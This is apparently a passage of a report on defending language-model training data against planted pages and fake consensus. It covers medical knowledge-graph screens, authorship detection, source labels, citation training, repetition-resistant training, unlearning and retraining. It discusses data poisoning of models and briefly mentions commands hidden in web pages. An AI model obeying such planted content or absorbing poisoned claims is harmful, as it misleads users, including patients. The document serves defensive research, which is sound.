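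When a web page cites a paper to support a claim, a language model could compare the claim with the paper and might notice that the paper is about something else. It could not do this for a remark that the page says a professor made at a conference. The professor's signature on the quotation would confirm it, but honest journalists don't obtain signatures for their quotations, so a missing signature would not show that the quotation is fake.

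### Checking medical claims against a knowledge graph

A developer can also check a page's claims regardless of who wrote them. Alber and colleagues built such a check for medicine, described in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. It relies on a knowledge graph, a database of short statements that each link two concepts, such as a drug and the disease it may treat. Their graph contains 21,706 concepts and 416,302 statements, which software compiled from biomedical papers.

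GPT-4 first breaks a passage into statements of the same form. A smaller language model matches each concept and relation to the closest one in the graph, so "lung cancer" also matches "lung carcinoma". The program then looks for the matched statement in the graph and treats it as false if it isn't there. A separate step handles negations, because without it the program treated "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" as the opposite claim.

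The team designed the screen to check a model's output, not its training data. NYU Langone reports that the screen ran in near-real time in a simulation. It detected 91.9% of harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. Its overall accuracy was 78.1%.

Those three figures also imply that the screen flagged more than half of the harmless test passages. Let h be the share of test passages that were harmful. As shares of all passages, the screen missed 0.081h and wrongly flagged 0.919h × 0.197/0.803, or about 0.225h. These errors add up to the 21.9% of passages that it got wrong, so h was about 0.71. The false alarms therefore made up about 16% of all passages, and only about 29% of all passages were harmless.

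| How the statements were extracted | Harmful passages detected | Flagged passages that were harmful | Harmless passages flagged (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically | 91.9% | 80.3% | 56% |
| Manually | 93.0% | 80.9% | 22% |

False alarms matter for training data because false pages make up a much smaller share of it than of the test. Suppose a developer has a million medical pages, of which 10,000 are false, and the screen performs as it did in the test. With automatic extraction, it would catch about 9,200 false pages and flag over half a million legitimate ones. Even at the lower false-alarm rate, it would flag more than 200,000 legitimate pages. Developers could use such a screen to select pages for closer inspection, but not to choose which ones to delete.

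Most errors seem to arise when software turns ordinary prose into statements, or when a true statement is missing from the graph. The database lookup itself was right 99.4% of the time when the team tested it on 100,000 statements from the graph, some of them altered to make them false. The team also tried using UMLS, a large medical vocabulary maintained by the US National Institutes of Health, as the reference. The screen then recognised only about 11% of true, harmless statements, because UMLS lists few relationships other than synonyms.

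A graph compiled from published papers can also contain false statements if some of those papers are fraudulent. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues investigated whether an attacker could poison such graphs with machine-written text.

A more basic limitation for detecting a fake consensus is that the graph links drugs, diseases and symptoms but doesn't record how many specialists accept a claim. A page that made no false medical statements could pass even if it exaggerated the support for a real minority view or left out a drug's effect on the liver.

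### Finding many pages from one hand

Developers can identify a fake consensus without checking whether the claim is true if they can show that the pages making it have the same author. Common Crawl's engineers already look for groups of sites that link to one another. Other possible signs of a common origin include domains registered in the same week, identical page templates and a shared advertising account. References to the same non-existent paper would be stronger evidence, because two authors who didn't use the same chatbot are unlikely to invent the same paper independently.

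The developer could then keep one page from the group, or reduce the weight of all of them until they count as a single source. This would avoid counting one author as ten, without requiring the developer to judge the claim. The method also produces false alarms, since a hospital chain or a charity may run dozens of local sites from one template. It works best against large operations such as the Slovak content farm. A few hundred pages on ordinary-looking sites would provide much less evidence. The developer would also need to look for these signs before extraction discards most of the page code.

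### Putting the source in front of the text

Allen-Zhu and Li proposed adding site names to pretraining text. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on real web pages in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. For the first 90% of training, they put each site's domain name in front of its documents. They trained the model to predict each document's text with the name as context, but not to predict the name itself. They left the names out for the last 10% because models trained with names throughout did worse on prompts without them.

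A model with 1.6 billion weights trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten general tests, compared with 55.7% for ordinary training. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. The method adds almost no computation, and it also helped models with up to 8 billion weights.

The model had learned to distinguish between sites. It scored 60.9% on a test of common sense when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% when it began with that of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive content. To defend against planted pages, a model would need to learn in a similar way to associate a false claim with the site that published it. But these results measure general ability, and do not show whether the model would repeat the claim when a prompt names no site.

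Invented addresses also raised average scores slightly when the researchers put a suitable one, such as factquizmaster.com, in front of each test. The model evidently responds to how an address sounds, and anyone can register a domain with a reassuring name. Replacing each name with a meaningless code might solve this problem, because the model could learn to associate a code with reliability only from the pages that carried it. Gao and colleagues tested coded addresses and concluded that the labels help mainly by grouping documents from the same source.

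*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) also found that including web addresses speeds up training. A model trained with full addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Labels for a page's topic or quality score did not speed up training. In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with labels were worse than ordinary models at working out the kind of text from a short prompt. They did better than ordinary models on longer prompts.

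### Teaching a model to cite its training data

A model could also learn to name the document behind an answer. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues tried this with a model of 1.1 billion weights in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024). They created 100,000 short documents of facts about fictional people and gave each one an identifier. They trained the model on all the documents, then used questions about half of them to teach it to follow each answer with the identifier of the source document. They tested it on questions about the other half.

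The model's ability to cite documents depended on where the identifier appeared. When it appeared only once, at the beginning or end of a document, the model could seldom cite documents from the second half. When it followed every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly and ranked the right document first for 47.3% of those, so both the answer and the source were right for about 42% of the questions. Repeating the identifiers increased the number of training tokens by about 80%. The model could also cite documents with a single identifier at the end if it first learned to recite the rest of the document after its answer, but this made each answer longer.

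The test was easier than the real web in one respect, because each fact appeared in only one document. A fake consensus might have hundreds of supporting pages, and a list of them would look like good evidence unless someone checked who had published them. Khalifa and colleagues suggest labelling only sources known to be reliable, such as Wikipedia, to save resources. If the model could not cite a reliable document for a claim, readers would then at least have a reason to doubt it.

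### Training against repetition

Repeated text can outweigh a better source in a model's prompt, and Schuster and colleagues developed a way to reduce this effect. They made a copy of a Gemma model with 4 billion weights and trained the copy to answer as the original did without repetition. Each training example had two versions, one with two conflicting tables and one with one of the tables repeated. The training minimised:

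0.2 × D(original on U, copy on U) + 0.8 × D(original on U, copy on R)

U is the prompt without repetition, R is the same prompt with a repeated table, and D measures how far apart the two models' answer probabilities are. The first term preserves the original model's preferences between sources, and the second penalises the copy for changing its answer because of the repetition.

The team trained the copy on tables attributed to newspapers and private individuals, then tested it on tables from government agencies, social media users and no named source. They also told it to consider the credibility of sources. When a table without a source competed with a government one, repetition shifted the original model's preference by 45.9 percentage points. It shifted the copy's preference by 9.55 points, a reduction of 79.2%. The copy kept 72.5% of the original preference for the government table.

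This training could help a chatbot whose search returns several of a forger's pages at once, but it does not change how a model learns from repeated claims in pretraining. Schuster and colleagues note that simply deleting the duplicates would also have worked in their test, and that they do not know whether the training carries over to more realistic tasks.

*Origin Is All You Need* (2026) describes another defence for text in the prompt. The defence builds labels of origin into the model's internal calculations, so that the model can distinguish its operator's instructions from text on a web page. This is meant to stop the model from obeying commands hidden in the page. A false medical claim isn't a command, so the model could still repeat it.

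### Tracing an answer back to its sources

If a planted claim reaches a finished model, the developer would want to find the pages responsible. The definitive test would be to remove one document, retrain the model and see whether the answer changed. This would take a separate training run for every document, which *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025), a survey, calls infeasible for large language models. Researchers therefore estimate a document's influence from the model's internal calculations or look for memorised text. These estimates are hard to verify because the exact answer is unavailable for comparison.

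*DebugLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to report which dataset had taught them an answer. Each of the five datasets had its own tag. When the developer adds a special marker to a prompt, the model answers and then outputs a tag. Two models with 8 billion weights identified the right dataset about 96% of the time on questions they had not trained on. A separate classifier with 1 billion weights did slightly better, at about 98%, but required an additional program.

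The developer can also add a dataset's tag to the prompt to make the model refuse questions related to that dataset. In tests, this required no retraining, and the models refused nearly all of those questions and almost none of the others. However, the refusal covers everything the model learned from the dataset, and that knowledge remains in the weights.

Mo and colleagues used whole datasets in post-training, but planted pages enter through pretraining. If a developer gave all of Common Crawl one tag, the tag would provide little information, and suppressing it would disable most of the model's knowledge. Tags for individual sites would be more useful, but the web has tens of millions of sites, and a forger can spread a claim across many of them.

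### Correcting or replacing the model

Changing the prompt or adding some training may not be enough to repair a poisoned model. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* describes three attempts:

- instructing the model to follow the best medical evidence and avoid harmful answers,
- adding a relevant abstract from a collection of 23 million to the prompt, and
- training the model further on 16,407 medical questions and answers.

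None of them significantly reduced the amount of harmful text. But these were base models, which had not learned to follow instructions or make good use of added text, so a finished assistant might respond better. The test with abstracts also used at most 30 prompts, too few to detect a modest improvement.

Unlearning is further training that aims to remove particular knowledge from a model, but it often seems to hide the knowledge instead. Knowledge that O'Brien and colleagues had suppressed soon came back, and some models that Tian and Rizoiu had corrected could name the true capitals but not use them in the guessing game. So as of 2026, a developer can often correct a model's direct answers to known questions, but can't be sure that the false claim is gone.

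Retraining a model without the planted pages is the most reliable way to remove their effect. DFRLab calls a full retrain the only fix for propaganda in a model's weights, though that is too strong if the aim is only to correct a few answers. Retraining the larger Olmo 3 model would take about 1.4 million processor-hours, or about $2.75 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, and the largest commercial models cost far more. The developer must also find the planted pages first, or the new model will learn from them again.

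A developer would probably leave the pages out of the training data for its next model and correct the current model as well as possible. Neither step would help people who had already downloaded an open model.

### What developers say they use

The published methods for FineWeb and Dolma 3 use standard filters for spam, duplicates and quality, none of which look up authors or citations. Graf and colleagues report that current pipelines do not separate visitors' comments from the main text. The leading companies may check sources more thoroughly in their private filters.

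Signatures, citation checks and searches for common authorship are therefore only proposals for these open corpora. Source labels and training against repetition have worked in experiments, but not in ones that tested them against planted pages in pretraining.

### Who decides which sources to trust

Lists of trusted sources favour established institutions, which are sometimes wrong. In the early 1980s, most specialists blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that a bacterium caused many of them, and won a Nobel Prize for this work in 2005. A knowledge graph compiled from the literature of 1980 would have marked their claim as false. Schuster and colleagues generally favour trust in institutions, but warn that lobbyists can capture them and that marginalised people are sometimes more credible than official sources. They do not believe any single ranking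 of sources suits every context.

The ulcer example is mainly an argument against content checks. Marshall and Warren were real doctors who published under their own names in the Lancet, so a check of authors and citations would have passed them. It would also pass a doctor who writes forty articles against a vaccine under her own name. A developer who wants to keep honest dissent therefore has a reason to prefer identity checks and to use a knowledge graph only to select pages for human review.

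Identity checks could still exclude people without credentials, such as patients who notice a side effect before any researcher does. The developer can largely avoid this by checking only the affiliations and studies that a page cites. A patient who describes her own symptoms cites no trial and names no university, so the program has nothing to check. A page that cites a non-existent trial fails, whoever wrote it. The developer could also give doubtful pages less weight instead of deleting them, which would keep unusual views in the corpus.

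Sources in small languages are harder to verify. The graph that Alber and colleagues used comes from a database with English and Chinese vocabularies, and many journals in other languages have no DOIs. A strict check would remove much of the honest text in these languages. A forger also needs fewer pages to make up a large share of the text in a small language, so the languages with the weakest records may need the most protection.

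For each language, developers could ask librarians and scientists who speak it to maintain the list of sources, and could measure how much honest text each check removes. This takes money and skilled people, but it can start small. In the audit of Slovak text, for example, a native speaker labeled small samples of pages.
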